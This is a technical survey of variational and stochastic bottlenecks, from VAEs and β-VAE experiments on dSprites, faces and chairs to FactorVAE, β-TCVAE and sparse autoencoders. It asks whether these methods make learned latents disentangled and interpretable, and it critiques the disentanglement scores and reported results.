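# Variational and stochastic bottlenecks: do they make learned representations easier to interpret?

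## What a noisy bottleneck is and what it is meant to achieve

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, its internal code for the input, before it produces an output. A stochastic bottleneck is a layer that adds random noise to such a list, which limits how much information gets through. A variational bottleneck also adds a term to the training objective that penalizes the information that gets through. The design comes from statistics, where researchers used it to fit probabilistic models to large data sets. Since 2017, many researchers have also hoped that a network with such a bottleneck would learn a code in which each number has one meaning that a person can state.

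### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input through an intermediate code. An encoder maps the input x to a code z, a decoder maps z to a reconstruction x̂, and training adjusts both to make the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖² small. Each number in the code is a *latent*. If the code had room for everything, the network could copy its input, so the designer has to restrict the code. The classic way is to limit its length. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare the result to principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that also tries to keep as much of the data's variance as possible in a few numbers. Minimizing the squared error doesn't determine what each latent means, because one could mix all the latents together by any invertible transformation, build the inverse into the decoder, and get exactly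 the same error.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, changed what the encoder puts out. In their variational autoencoder (VAE) the encoder gives two numbers for each latent, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw:

z = μ + σε

Here ε is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and the distribution of z for one input is the *posterior*. Writing the draw this way puts all the randomness in ε, which does not depend on the network's weights, so ordinary gradient training works on μ and σ as it does on any other outputs. In Kingma and Welling's main example, the noise in one latent is also independent of the noise in the others. The posterior's covariance matrix then has non-zero entries only on its diagonal, and the posterior is called a *diagonal posterior*.

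The training objective has two terms. The reconstruction term measures how well the decoder recovers x from the noisy z. The other is the KL term, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It compares the posterior with a fixed *prior*, usually the standard normal. For a single latent the divergence is the average, over draws of z from the posterior, of the log of the posterior density minus the log of the prior density. When one puts in the two normal densities, the constants cancel and three pieces remain: −½ log σ² from the width of the posterior, −½ from the average of (z − μ)²/σ², and ½(μ² + σ²) from the average of z². Summed over the latents, this gives

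KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

*KL Divergence Between Gaussians* (Muñoz and Ramele, 2026) derives the general version, in which the noise may be correlated between latents. In the diagonal case, the μ² term penalises moving the mean away from zero. The rest of the formula is zero at σ = 1 and rises on either side, without limit as σ shrinks towards zero. A latent with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 has a KL divergence of about 0.82 nats, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms (about 1.44 bits).

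Yu (2020) explains in *A Tutorial on VAEs* that the reconstruction term pushes the encoder towards larger means and smaller deviations, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio, and that the KL term counteracts this. The two terms have equal weight in an ordinary VAE. A β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β, usually above 1.

### How much one latent can carry

Suppose that a latent's mean varies from input to input with variance Var(μ), and that the noise has variance σ². The decoder has to infer μ from a noisy reading of it, and the noise puts a ceiling on what one reading can convey. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, state the ceiling as at most about

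½ log(1 + Var(μ)/σ²) nats

This is the standard capacity of a channel with Gaussian noise, and a latent reaches it when its means follow a normal distribution. With Var(μ) = 1 and σ = 1, the capacity is ½ log 2, or 0.35 nats. This is half a bit, which is too little to convey the answer to one yes-or-no question reliably. With σ = 0.5, the capacity is ½ log 5, or 0.80 nats. Halving σ more than doubles the capacity in this case, but once the noise is small, each further halving adds a roughly constant 0.69 nats.

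The formula depends only on the ratio of the two variances, so noise of a fixed size does not limit the information if the encoder can scale up all its means without limit. In a VAE, the KL term prevents this by penalizing μ². Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, describe the latents as a set of independent noisy channels and note that the KL term, averaged over the data, is an upper bound on the information that passes through them.

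The bound is not always tight. If the means are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average KL is 0.50 nats at σ = 1 and 0.82 nats at σ = 0.5, while the actual information is 0.35 and 0.80 nats. Demisse (2026) explains in *λ-VAE*, following earlier work by Hoffman and Johnson, that the average KL is the sum of the information and a mismatch between the prior and the latent's distribution over the whole data set. At σ = 1, the latent's total variance is 2 but the prior's is 1, and the KL term penalises this mismatch as well as the information.

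A latent switches off when its μ stays near 0 and its σ near 1 for every input. Its KL term is then close to zero, and so is the information it carries. The decoder receives only noise from this latent and learns to ignore it. Demisse shows that during training the KL term always pulls σ towards 1, and a latent stays active only as long as the reconstruction term pulls back hard enough. Trained VAEs therefore tend to have some latents with small σ, others with σ close to 1, and few in between.

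Some collapsed latents are harmless. In Demisse's example of black-and-white handwritten digits, the corner pixels carry no information, so a long code will have latents with nothing to encode. But the penalty can also collapse latents that would have been useful. When Demisse reduced the noise that reached the decoder but still computed the penalty from the original σ, the number of collapsed latents on such digits fell from 16 to 1. Collapsed latents also make it harder to judge how readable a code is, since a code may look tidy only because most of its latents are off.

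### Disentangled is not the same as interpretable

Much of the work on these models uses synthetic images, in which the experimenter knows the *factors*, which are the properties that vary from image to image, such as position or size. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, call a code disentangled when single latents are sensitive to changes in single factors and relatively insensitive to changes in the others. This requires more than statistical independence. Higgins and colleagues point out that the uncorrelated latents produced by principal component analysis need not line up with the factors.

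A latent is *interpretable* if a person can state its meaning and use that statement to predict how the latent behaves. A disentangled latent can fail this test. Suppose images show a white square in one of ten columns, and a latent depends only on the column. Its value is 0.3 for the first column, −1.2 for the second, 0.9 for the third, and so on in no order. The latent is perfectly disentangled, but someone who knows that it encodes horizontal position still cannot tell whether it will rise or fall when the square moves one column to the right. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, prove that disentanglement puts no limit on how complicated the map from a factor to its latent may be. They therefore also require that the latent, on average, only rise or only fall as the factor increases.

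Noise does somewhat discourage this kind of scrambling. When the posteriors of two inputs overlap, the decoder will sometimes reconstruct the wrong one, and Burgess and colleagues observe that the resulting error is smaller if the two inputs look alike. Training a VAE therefore favours giving neighbouring positions neighbouring values.

A noisy bottleneck has no such reason to prefer factors that people understand, so a latent could track a real factor accurately and still mean nothing to the person looking at it. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an apple that looks ripe. Its appearance is caused by biological processes in the tree that most people have no concept for, though nearly everyone understands "redness". They add that interpretability varies with the reader, since a doctor understands a term like "intraepithelial" and most patients don't.

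Two disentanglement scores recur in this literature. The mutual information gap, or MIG, takes the difference in mutual information between the two latents most informative about each factor, divides it by the factor's entropy, and averages the results over factors. DCI, introduced by Eastwood and Williams, trains predictors of the factors from the latents. It scores disentanglement (how far each latent matters for only one factor), completeness (how far each factor depends on only one latent) and informativeness (how accurate the predictions are). Both MIG and DCI require data with known factors, which ordinary text lacks. MIG would also give the scrambled latent above the same score as the unscrambled one, because mutual information does not depend on the order of the values. *GlanceNets* (2022), an earlier paper from Marconato's group, makes the same criticism of most disentanglement measures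 and adapts DCI to estimate how simple the map from factor to latent is.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study the inside of language models took an interest in this because single neurons are hard to interpret, often responding in several unrelated contexts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, report the leading explanation, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 and called *superposition*. A layer with 512 numbers can have only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but the network may benefit from representing many more properties of text. It can do so by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, which causes some interference between them. The interference stays low as long as few of the properties occur at the same time. Each neuron then contributes to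 many directions, so its activity has no single meaning.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo this. It encodes the activations of the network under study into a code that usually has more latents than there are numbers in the activations, but only a few latents may be non-zero for any one input. Cunningham and colleagues achieved this by adding a penalty on the sum of the latents' absolute values to the squared error. The *Top-K* rule limits the number directly by keeping the K largest latents for each input and setting the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each active latent by a direction in activation space and adds up the results. A latent and its direction together make up one *feature*. The idea is that a single piece of text involves few concepts even if the whole language involves a great many, so a code with few active latents should tend to give each concept its own latent.

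Learned features can often be interpreted. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active mostly on apostrophes, and removing it from the model's activations lowered the predicted probability of a following "s" more than that of any other token. To measure interpretability more widely, they had GPT-4 write a description of each feature and a model use that description to predict the feature's activity on other text. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and real activity. On average, their features scored higher than neurons and the directions from several older methods, although the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. Individual scores varied widely. Among the first five features in one layer, the description "the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored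 −0.11, so the second description was useless for predicting its feature's activity.

SAEs have also had mixed results in practice. Peng and colleagues review large comparisons in which simple methods were better than SAEs at detecting concepts named in advance, and prompting was better at steering a model towards a concept. They argue that SAEs are most useful when researchers don't yet know which concepts to look for. This use depends heavily on features that people can interpret, so a training method that made the features cleaner would be useful.

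### Why noise might separate meanings

Higgins and colleagues expected a tight bottleneck to favour the most efficient code for the data. They reasoned that if the data come from independent factors, an efficient code would keep those factors apart. Baker, Li and colleagues made a similar argument for SAEs in an August 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Sampling creates a "blurred area" around each feature's activation, and they hypothesised that features would "push away from each other to avoid overlap". Noise makes similar codes hard to tell apart, and confusing them makes reconstruction worse, so the model should represent distinct things with distinct latents.

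The first steps of this argument are sound, since overlapping posteriors do cause errors, but the last step is doubtful. Two codes can move apart along a single latent or along a direction that mixes several latents, and either would reduce the confusion without giving anything its own latent. Noise may also have the opposite effect. Baker and Li note that it first erases the distinctions between nearly identical latents, and they had expected it to favour fewer, more general features.

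How well the argument holds may depend on which part of the bottleneck produces the effect. A standard VAE has three parts that are easy to confuse: the penalty, the noise and the diagonal posterior. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) notes that a VAE without the noise and the penalty is a classical autoencoder. But a designer can also change one at a time. Fixing σ at 1 in the formula and never sampling removes the noise and reduces the KL term to ½ Σ μ², an ordinary penalty on large values. Demisse's experiment instead reduced the noise and kept the same formula for the penalty.

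The diagonal posterior is a further choice, because noise that is correlated across latents can be just as strong and carry just as heavy a penalty. Yu suggests that the diagonal restriction, which Kingma and Welling adopted as a convenient approximation, "may also naturally encourage disentanglement". The general KL formula gives some support to this, because its value stays the same when the whole code, including the noise, is rotated. Neither the penalty nor the amount of noise can therefore favour the individual latents over any other set of directions, but the diagonal restriction does single them out.

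## The β-VAE experiments on images, 2017 and 2018

The first models in this line, β-VAEs, keep the noise and diagonal posterior of an ordinary VAE and change only the penalty, multiplying the KL term by β. Higgins and colleagues at Google DeepMind named the model in 2017, a year after the idea appeared.

### An idea from neuroscience

An old theory of perception holds that the brain removes redundancy from sensory input and represents its statistically independent parts separately. In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) proposed putting an artificial network under the same pressures. A VAE suited this purpose because its KL term limits how much information the code can carry and its prior treats the latents as independent. They weighted the KL term by β and suggested tuning β to match the pressure in the brain's object-recognition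 pathway. Nobody can measure that pressure, so they tried different values and looked at the results.

One of their tests used a drawing of an "amoeba" with four arms. The arm lengths varied in two linked pairs, so certain combinations of lengths never occurred. The model gave each pair one latent, with a third latent switching between two halves of one pair's range. This is the efficient solution because two numbers determine all four lengths. A person looking at the pictures might well have described each of the four arms separately instead.

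They also tested whether the latents would work on images unlike those in training. After they removed about 45% of the combinations of factors from a data set of simple shapes, a model with β = 4 still separated the factors in images with the missing combinations, while a model with β = 0 did much worse. They also took an encoder that had seen only hearts, ovals and squares, and connected it through a linear map to a decoder for mushrooms, rectangles and triangles. The combined model got the position, size and rotation of the new shapes roughly right. Its normalised pixel mismatch was 0.42, compared with 0.93 with β = 0.

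These comparisons show only that some penalty is better than none. At β = 0 the encoder can shrink its noise to almost nothing, which makes the model close to a classical autoencoder. The natural comparison for a β-VAE is the ordinary VAE, with β = 1. The 2016 preprint reported well-separated latents at β = 1 for rotating chairs and a first-person maze game. The case for going above 1 rested mainly on the simple shapes, and the 2017 paper made β > 1 central to the method.

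### The objective as a limit on capacity

Higgins and colleagues derived the objective from a constraint. They wanted the best reconstruction that a model can achieve while its KL term stays below some cap ε:

maximise E[log p(x|z)] subject to KL < ε

Here p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image x when it sees the noisy code z, and E is the average over the noise. A standard method of optimisation, Lagrange multipliers, turns the cap into a price:

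F = E[log p(x|z)] − β(KL − ε)

For a fixed β, the product βε is a constant that no change to the network's weights can affect. Dropping it gives the β-VAE objective:

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL

A tighter cap on the KL term corresponds to a larger β. At the optimum, β is the rate at which the reconstruction term improves as the cap loosens. With β = 4, a model will increase the KL by one nat only if this raises the log probability of the image by at least four nats, compared with one nat in an ordinary VAE, where β = 1.

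The derivation only requires that β is not negative. The case for setting it above 1 is a separate hypothesis with two parts. The first is that an efficient code keeps independent factors apart, and the second is that the KL term encourages the latents to be independent of one another given the image. The second part can't be right as stated, because a diagonal posterior already ensures this at any β. However, a higher β does push the latents' distribution over the whole data set towards a prior in which they are independent.

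Neither argument determines how large β should be. The best value depends on the data and the network, and Higgins and colleagues wrote that it can't be learned directly in training. They needed a way to compare models with different values of β, but could not use reconstruction error because they expected a higher β to make it worse.

### How the score works

Their score requires a program that can draw an image from any chosen set of factor values. The program draws two images with the same value for one factor, say size, and random values for everything else. The encoder gives the mean of each latent for both images. The absolute difference between the two means, averaged over many such pairs, gives one number per latent. If a single latent encodes size, its average difference will be near zero, while the other latents will differ by varying amounts.

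Higgins and colleagues then repeated this many times with different factors and trained a linear classifier on the averaged differences to predict which factor the paired images had in common. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new examples. With four factors, guessing gives 25%. They chose a linear classifier so that it could not disentangle the factors itself, and they took success with such a simple classifier as a sign that the code was interpretable. Passing this test is a much weaker requirement than a person being able to state what a latent means.

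A small example shows what the score detects. Suppose there are two factors, a and b, and the code mixes them completely:

z₁ = a + b and z₂ = a − b

When two images share a, both latents differ by the difference in b, and vice versa. If a and b vary over the same range, the classifier can do no better than chance at telling the two cases apart, so the score correctly reflects the mixing. But if a varies over twice the range of b, both differences are about twice as large when b is the shared factor, and the classifier can separate the cases by size alone. With enough pairs in each average, the same mixed code then gets nearly the maximum score.

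Kim and Mnih pointed out another weakness of the score in 2018. If three of four factors have their own latents, the classifier can identify the fourth by elimination, since it must be the shared factor whenever none of the three latents stays constant. A code that separates all four factors will score well, but the score can also reach 100% with one factor left unseparated.

### Scores on simple shapes

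For the main test, Higgins and colleagues made 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each shows a heart, an oval or a square at one of 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, in one of 6 sizes and 40 rotations. Other researchers have used this data set, called dSprites, ever since. The β-VAE had ten latents and β = 4.

Higgins et al. (2017) compared β-VAE with an ordinary VAE of the same design, principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA), InfoGAN and DC-IGN. PCA and ICA are older linear methods; ICA looks for directions in the data that are statistically independent. InfoGAN trains a network to generate images from random inputs while keeping some of those inputs easy to recover from the image. DC-IGN is an autoencoder that receives partial supervision about the factors that vary across the images.

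The table below gives their scores next to those from a rerun by Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021) in *β-VAE Reproducibility*. Both columns use four factors: the two positions, size and rotation.

| Code | Original score (%) | Mean score in the rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True factor values | 100 | – |
| DC-IGN | 99.3 | – |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.2 | 89.1 |
| PCA, first ten components | 84.9 | 89.0 |
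| InfoGAN | 73.5 | – |
| VAE, β = 1 | 61.6 | 82.4 |
| Raw pixels | 45.8 | – |
| VAE before training | 44.1 | – |
| ICA | 42.0 | 83.9 |

In the original results, the β-VAE matched the partly supervised method and beat the ordinary VAE by almost 38 points. This result made the model famous, but the way the group calculated it was flattering. They trained each model ten times from different random starting points, scored each copy three times, and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores, saying that a few training runs had failed. They did this for every model, but it hides how often a β-VAE fails and helps explain why its reported spread was only 0.1 points.

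Fil and colleagues kept all their runs. The standard deviation for β = 4 was about 16 points, and the lead over the ordinary VAE shrank to 7 points in the mean, or 14 in the median. PCA, which has neither noise nor a KL term, did as well as the β-VAE on average. ICA improved the most, which they attributed to careful tuning. They often got close to 100% with a convolutional network, which is better suited to images than the fully connected one in the original test. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) reports another rerun, in which the β-VAE averaged 82%. The direction of the original result has held up on this data set, but its size depends on the network, the baselines and which runs are counted.

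The original score also left out shape, one of the data set's five factors. Fil and colleagues suspected that shape was omitted because the β-VAE had not learned to separate it. When they included it, the mean score for β = 4 fell from 89% to 75%.

In the model that Higgins and colleagues displayed, one latent tracked horizontal position, one vertical position and one size. Two more tracked rotation, roughly as the sine and cosine of the angle. These two completed one cycle per full turn for a heart, two for an oval and four for a square, which looks the same after each quarter turn. So a reader has to know the shape to interpret the value of a rotation latent. The position latents are much closer to fully interpretable, because a simple description is enough to predict what they do.

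The β-VAE did less well on an extra test in the appendix, where a linear classifier had to predict the value of each factor, such as which of the 32 columns the shape was in. Higgins and colleagues expected this to be trivial with a disentangled code. The β-VAE averaged 43% across all five factors, compared with 41% for PCA and 22% for the ordinary VAE. PCA was better on position, with about 60% against 50%, and the β-VAE was better on the other three factors. The task accounts for some of the difficulty, since picking one of 32 columns with a linear rule requires a very precise code. Still, although the β-VAE scored 99% on naming the shared factor, a linear classifier could recover the factor values from its code only modestly well.

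### Faces, chairs and judgement by eye

On more realistic images the group relied on *latent traversals*. To make one, a researcher encodes an image, holds all but one of the latents fixed, varies the remaining one from −3 to 3, and looks at how the decoded picture changes. A latent counts as disentangled if only one recognisable thing changes.

On CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, Higgins and colleagues used β = 250. They found separate latents for the direction of the face, emotion and hair style, and others for skin colour, image saturation and a change from an elderly man to a younger woman. In the ordinary VAE, the latent that turned the head also changed the emotion, the gender and whether the person wore glasses. The β-VAE's latent for age also changed gender, but Higgins and colleagues still listed it among the factors the model had discovered, so deciding what counts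 as "one recognisable thing" involves some judgement. InfoGAN found a latent for sunglasses, which the β-VAE didn't cleanly separate.

On images of 3D chairs, with β = 5, the β-VAE had latents for viewing angle, width and leg style. It could also draw an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination missing from the data. On 3D models of faces, with β = 20, it separated viewing direction, height of view and lighting. The ordinary VAE also did fairly well on the faces and had trouble mainly with viewing direction.

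The values of β run from 4 to 250, but they aren't directly comparable as measures of how tight the bottleneck was, because the reconstruction term sums over pixels and so grows with image size relative to the KL term. Higgins and colleagues suggested comparing βM/N, where M is the number of latents and N the number of values in the image. This normalized value was about 0.01 for the simple shapes and 0.65 for CelebA, so normalizing doesn't remove the gap. Part of the gap may come from the decoder. The CelebA model assumed Gaussian noise in each pixel, which makes the reconstruction term the squared error divided by twice the assumed variance. Doubling that variance has the same effect on training as doubling β. Differences in the decoder could also explain why the 2016 preprint reported a clean latent for the rotation of chairs at β = 1, whereas the 2017 paper, with a different decoder and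 more latents, showed an ordinary VAE mixing up the chairs' properties.

With labels for at least some factors, researchers could try several values of β and keep the one with the best score. Without labels, Higgins and colleagues recommended inspecting the traversals. Both methods led to about the same value on the simple shapes. For photographs of celebrities, inspection was the only option, because no one could change a single factor, such as hair, and keep the rest of the photograph the same. Higgins and colleagues therefore used the same traversals to select their model and to show that it was interpretable, and they judged the traversals themselves. They did not test whether anyone else could say what a latent meant or predict its effect.

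Fil and colleagues compared scores with traversals on the simple shapes. Their models and the original one had nearly perfect scores, but when they looked at the traversals, they thought that generally only two of the five latents had been learned well, and that even those might be mixed. This is also a judgement by eye, made by people with different expectations, but it is consistent with the score's weaknesses.

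### What a higher β costs

Higgins and colleagues acknowledged that increasing β often made reconstructions blurrier and could make the model lose factors that change only a few pixels. Sharp reconstructions tended to come from codes that mixed the factors. They argued that users who want a good code should not insist on perfect reconstructions, though they thought the right network and β could often achieve both.

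For a given number of latents, the separation score rose with β to a peak and then fell. Higgins and colleagues attributed the fall to the channel becoming too small for all the factors, which forces several of them together. Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, found the same rise and fall on three image data sets with β from 1 to 256. They argue instead that at high β the latents carry so little information about any factor that measures like MIG have nothing left to compare. A low score may therefore mean that the latents are nearly empty if β is high, or that they mix factors if β is low.

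The useful range of β also depends on the data, so a value that works on one data set is a poor guide to what will work on another. On the most complex of their three synthetic data sets, rendered scenes of a robot arm, Fil and colleagues got their best score at β = 0.1. They suspected that the reconstruction term differs in size relative to the KL term on such images, so the same β has a different effect.

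The factors in the data also have to vary in small steps. When the group thinned out the simple shapes so that neighbouring positions, sizes and angles lay further apart, the score dropped. A smaller data set did not lower the score if its factors still varied in small steps. This agrees with the argument that noise makes a model place similar images near each other, which only helps if the data contain similar images. The condition is harder to meet with text, where there may be no intermediate steps between one word and another.

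The 2017 paper did not explain why latents aligned with the factors people find intuitive. It reported that this alignment was very common but "not guaranteed".

### Why the latents might line up

Burgess and colleagues, a DeepMind group that included Higgins, took up this question in a paper they first presented at a workshop in 2017. They called the cause of the alignment "currently unknown". They started by treating the latents as noisy channels. On this view, the code with the lowest loss is one in which posteriors overlap mainly where the images look alike.

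One experiment used images of a single soft white blob on a black background, which varied only in the blob's horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latents. Across most of the code, a small step in a latent moved the blob slightly, but at certain boundaries it made the blob jump, and near them the decoder sometimes drew two blobs. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two latents, and the blob moved smoothly throughout.

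The ordinary VAE had more capacity than it needed, so it could cover the area in patches that did not fit together. The β-VAE's code is clearly easier to interpret because there are fewer latents to look at and each behaves the same way everywhere. But smoothness alone doesn't put horizontal position in one latent and vertical position in the other. Burgess and colleagues noted that two latents aligned with the diagonals would be just as smooth.

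They explain the alignment by noting that some factors help reconstruction more than others. Drawing a shape a few pixels off causes a large error, whereas a slightly wrong angle causes a small one. The model should therefore encode position precisely and rotation coarsely. With a diagonal posterior, it can only do this by giving them different latents.

The arithmetic for two factors a and b is short. If each has its own latent, with noise variances σ₁² and σ₂², the decoder can recover a with error variance σ₁² and b with error variance σ₂². The model is free to make the first small and the second large. Suppose instead that the latents mix the factors equally:

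z₁ = (a + b)/√2 and z₂ = (a − b)/√2

The decoder recovers a by adding the two latents and dividing by √2, and b by subtracting them and dividing by √2. In both cases the error variance is (σ₁² + σ₂²)/2, so the two factors get the same precision whatever the noise levels, and a mixed code wastes capacity on the factor that matters less. If the noise could be correlated between latents, the mixed code could give the factors different precision, and its disadvantage would disappear. The explanation therefore needs both the penalty, which makes capacity scarce, and the diagonal posterior, which determines which codes use that capacity well.

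### Factors that enter one at a time

Burgess and colleagues trained a simplified generator on the same shapes to see which factors a model would encode first. The generator received the true factor values, added noise of a learned strength to each, and had to draw the image from the noisy values. They raised its total KL from 0.5 to 25 nats during training.

Below about 5 nats, the model used all its capacity to encode position, split equally between horizontal and vertical. At 3.1 nats its reconstructions were blurs in roughly the right place, as expected, since 1.55 nats per direction can distinguish only about five of the 32 positions. Size started to receive capacity at around 6 nats and was visible in the reconstructions at 7.3. Shape had appeared by 15.4 nats and rotation by 23.8, when the reconstructions were good.

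These figures are values of the KL term, which can be much larger than the information in the code. The factors contain only log 737,280, or 13.5 nats, so at least ten of the 23.8 nats must have come from the mismatch with the prior. The more useful result is the order in which the factors appear, which follows the number of pixels each one affects. That need not match what a person cares about. Someone sorting these pictures would probably name the shape first, but a model limited to 7 nats would not encode it.

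The experiment shows when a factor improves reconstruction enough to be worth encoding, but it is weaker evidence on how factors come to have separate latents. The generator received the factors already separated and added noise to each one individually, so it could not mix them. A β-VAE trained only on images also has to find the factors.

The argument also doesn't explain why the position latents would follow the horizontal and vertical axes rather than the diagonals. The two positions deserve the same precision, so σ₁ and σ₂ are equal, and in the calculation above the mixed code does exactly as well as the aligned one. Yet the position latents did line up with the horizontal and vertical axes in the β-VAE that Higgins and colleagues displayed, so something else must have contributed. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026)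 also concludes that diagonal noise favours particular axes, which depend on how the decoder responds to small changes in the code. Matching an axis to a named factor, according to the paper, takes further information or assumptions.

### Raising the capacity during training

The order of the factors suggested a new way to train. With a fixed β, capacity costs the same from beginning to end, and a price high enough to separate the factors also keeps the fine detail out for good. Burgess and colleagues proposed to start with almost no capacity and add it slowly. Position would then settle into its own latents while there was room for nothing else, and each later factor could take up a latent that was still unused. Their objective replaces the price with a target C for the KL term:

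E[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL − C|

The vertical bars denote an absolute value, so the loss rises whether the KL term is below the target C or above it. With γ = 1,000, the penalty is steep enough to keep the KL term close to C. For the simple shapes, C rose from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps.

Burgess and colleagues ran this on a coloured version of the shapes. In the traversals, five of the ten latents separately changed vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, three changed the colour, and two did nothing. Shape now had its own latent, unlike in the 2017 model. The reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. They concluded that the method separates the factors without the earlier loss of reconstruction accuracy.

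The return of detail is unsurprising because the bottleneck was no longer tight by the end of training. Its 25 nats were well above the 13.5 that the uncoloured shapes contain. The more interesting claim is that the factors stay separated after the bottleneck is loosened. The evidence for this was traversals from one model on the coloured shapes and one on chairs, with no disentanglement score, reconstruction error or count of failed runs. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, later scored the method alongside five others. They found that the methods' ranges of scores overlapped heavily and that the random seed mattered more than the choice of method.

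The code for the chair images was again hard to judge because the underlying factors weren't known. The reconstructions were good, and each latent seemed to change one or a few properties, such as the viewing angle, the size, or the style of the legs and back. But Burgess and colleagues acknowledged that with these richer images it was unclear what the separate latents should correspond to.

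## Attempts to keep the separation without the loss of detail

Raising β tends to separate the factors but also to lose detail. Burgess and colleagues tried to avoid this by gradually increasing capacity. In 2018 two other groups tried to find the part of the KL term that separates the factors, so that they could strengthen only that part. More recent methods learn β during training, sharpen the images with a second model, or combine the earlier penalties.

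### Why a large β blurs images

When the posteriors of several images overlap, the decoder can receive the same code z for any of them but can output only one image. Under squared error, the best output is the average of the candidates, weighted by how probable each one is given z. Averaging sharp edges in slightly different places produces a soft edge. A larger β makes the posteriors overlap more, so the decoder averages over images that differ more.

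A factor that affects few pixels can vanish altogether. Suppose a factor is normally distributed, changes the image linearly, and accounts for a variance of A summed over all pixels. One latent encodes it with noise variance σ², scaled so that the latent's total variance is 1, like the prior's. The best reconstruction then leaves an error of Aσ², and the average KL is −½ log σ². If the decoder assumes Gaussian pixel noise with variance s², this factor contributes to the loss

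Aσ²/(2s²) − (β/2) log σ²

The minimum is at σ² = βs²/A. But σ² can't exceed the latent's total variance of 1, so if A is below βs², the best choice is σ² = 1 and the latent carries no information.

Suppose s² = 1, the position of a face accounts for a variance of 40, and the size of an earring accounts for a variance of 3. With β = 1, the model encodes both, and each leaves an error of 1. With β = 4, position leaves an error of 4, and earring size falls below the threshold, so the model doesn't encode it. Every reconstruction then has an earring of average size, which leaves an error of 3.

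*Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) shows a β-VAE that dropped a factor in this way. Trained on the simple shapes, it used one latent each for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and none for rotation. It still got 100% on Higgins and colleagues' score, with shape left out of the test, because the classifier could identify rotation by elimination.

### The three parts of the KL term

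As Demisse explained, the average KL is the sum of the information in the code and a mismatch with the prior. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the mismatch again. Write q(z|x) for the posterior, p(z) for the prior, q(z) for the distribution of codes over the data set, and q(zⱼ) for the distribution of a single latent. The prior treats the latents as independent, so p(z) is the product of the p(zⱼ). For any code,

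log [q(z|x)/p(z)] = log [q(z|x)/q(z)] + log [q(z)/∏ q(zⱼ)] + Σ log [q(zⱼ)/p(zⱼ)]

since the extra terms on the right cancel. Averaging over images and noise gives

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ)) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The first part is the information that the code carries about the image. The second is the *total correlation*, which is zero only if the latents are independent. For two normally distributed latents with correlation ρ, it equals −½ log(1 − ρ²), or 0.51 nats at ρ = 0.8. The third part measures how far each latent's own distribution is from the prior. It is calculated separately for each latent, so it doesn't measure dependence between them.

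A β-VAE multiplies all three terms by β, so it penalizes information more heavily even if the latents become no more independent. Kim and Mnih, who worked with the two-part split, concluded that the penalty on information causes the poor reconstructions and may not be needed for separation. Chen and colleagues went further and claimed that β-VAEs work because they penalize total correlation. This contradicts Burgess and colleagues' account, in which limited capacity pushes the factors into separate latents. If Chen and colleagues are right, one can remove the extra penalty on information and keep the separation.

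### FactorVAE and β-TCVAE

Kim and Mnih kept the ordinary VAE objective and added a penalty on total correlation alone. They called the model FactorVAE:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL − γ · (total correlation)

Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE gives total correlation a weight of β and leaves the other two parts of the KL term at 1. The KL term already contains total correlation once, so this is the same objective as FactorVAE's with γ = β − 1. The two methods differ in how they estimate total correlation, which is hard to compute because q(z) is the average of the posteriors for all the images in the data set.

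FactorVAE estimates the total correlation with a second network, a discriminator. In each training step, the encoder produces two batches of codes, and the program shuffles each latent separately across the second batch, so a shuffled code might combine the position from one image with the size from another. Shuffling removes any dependence between latents but preserves each latent's own distribution. The discriminator learns to tell the original codes from the shuffled ones. If D(z) is its estimated probability that a code is original, the total correlation is roughly the average of log [D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over original codes. If the latents are independent, the two kinds of code have the same distribution, so D stays at ½ and the estimate is zero. In Kim and Mnih's tests, the discriminator always underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training and was lower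 with a larger γ.

β-TCVAE needs no second network. For a code z and a batch of M images out of N, it uses

log q(z) ≈ log [(1/NM) Σ q(z|xₘ)]

where the sum runs over the batch. This estimate is biased, but it adds no settings to tune.

A low total correlation means little by itself, since a code that carries no information also has a total correlation of zero. Kim and Mnih therefore compared models at equal reconstruction error. They also introduced a score that holds one factor fixed, varies the rest, finds the latent that varies least relative to its usual spread, and checks how well that latent identifies the fixed factor. Because the prediction uses only that latent, it can no longer identify a factor by ruling out the others.

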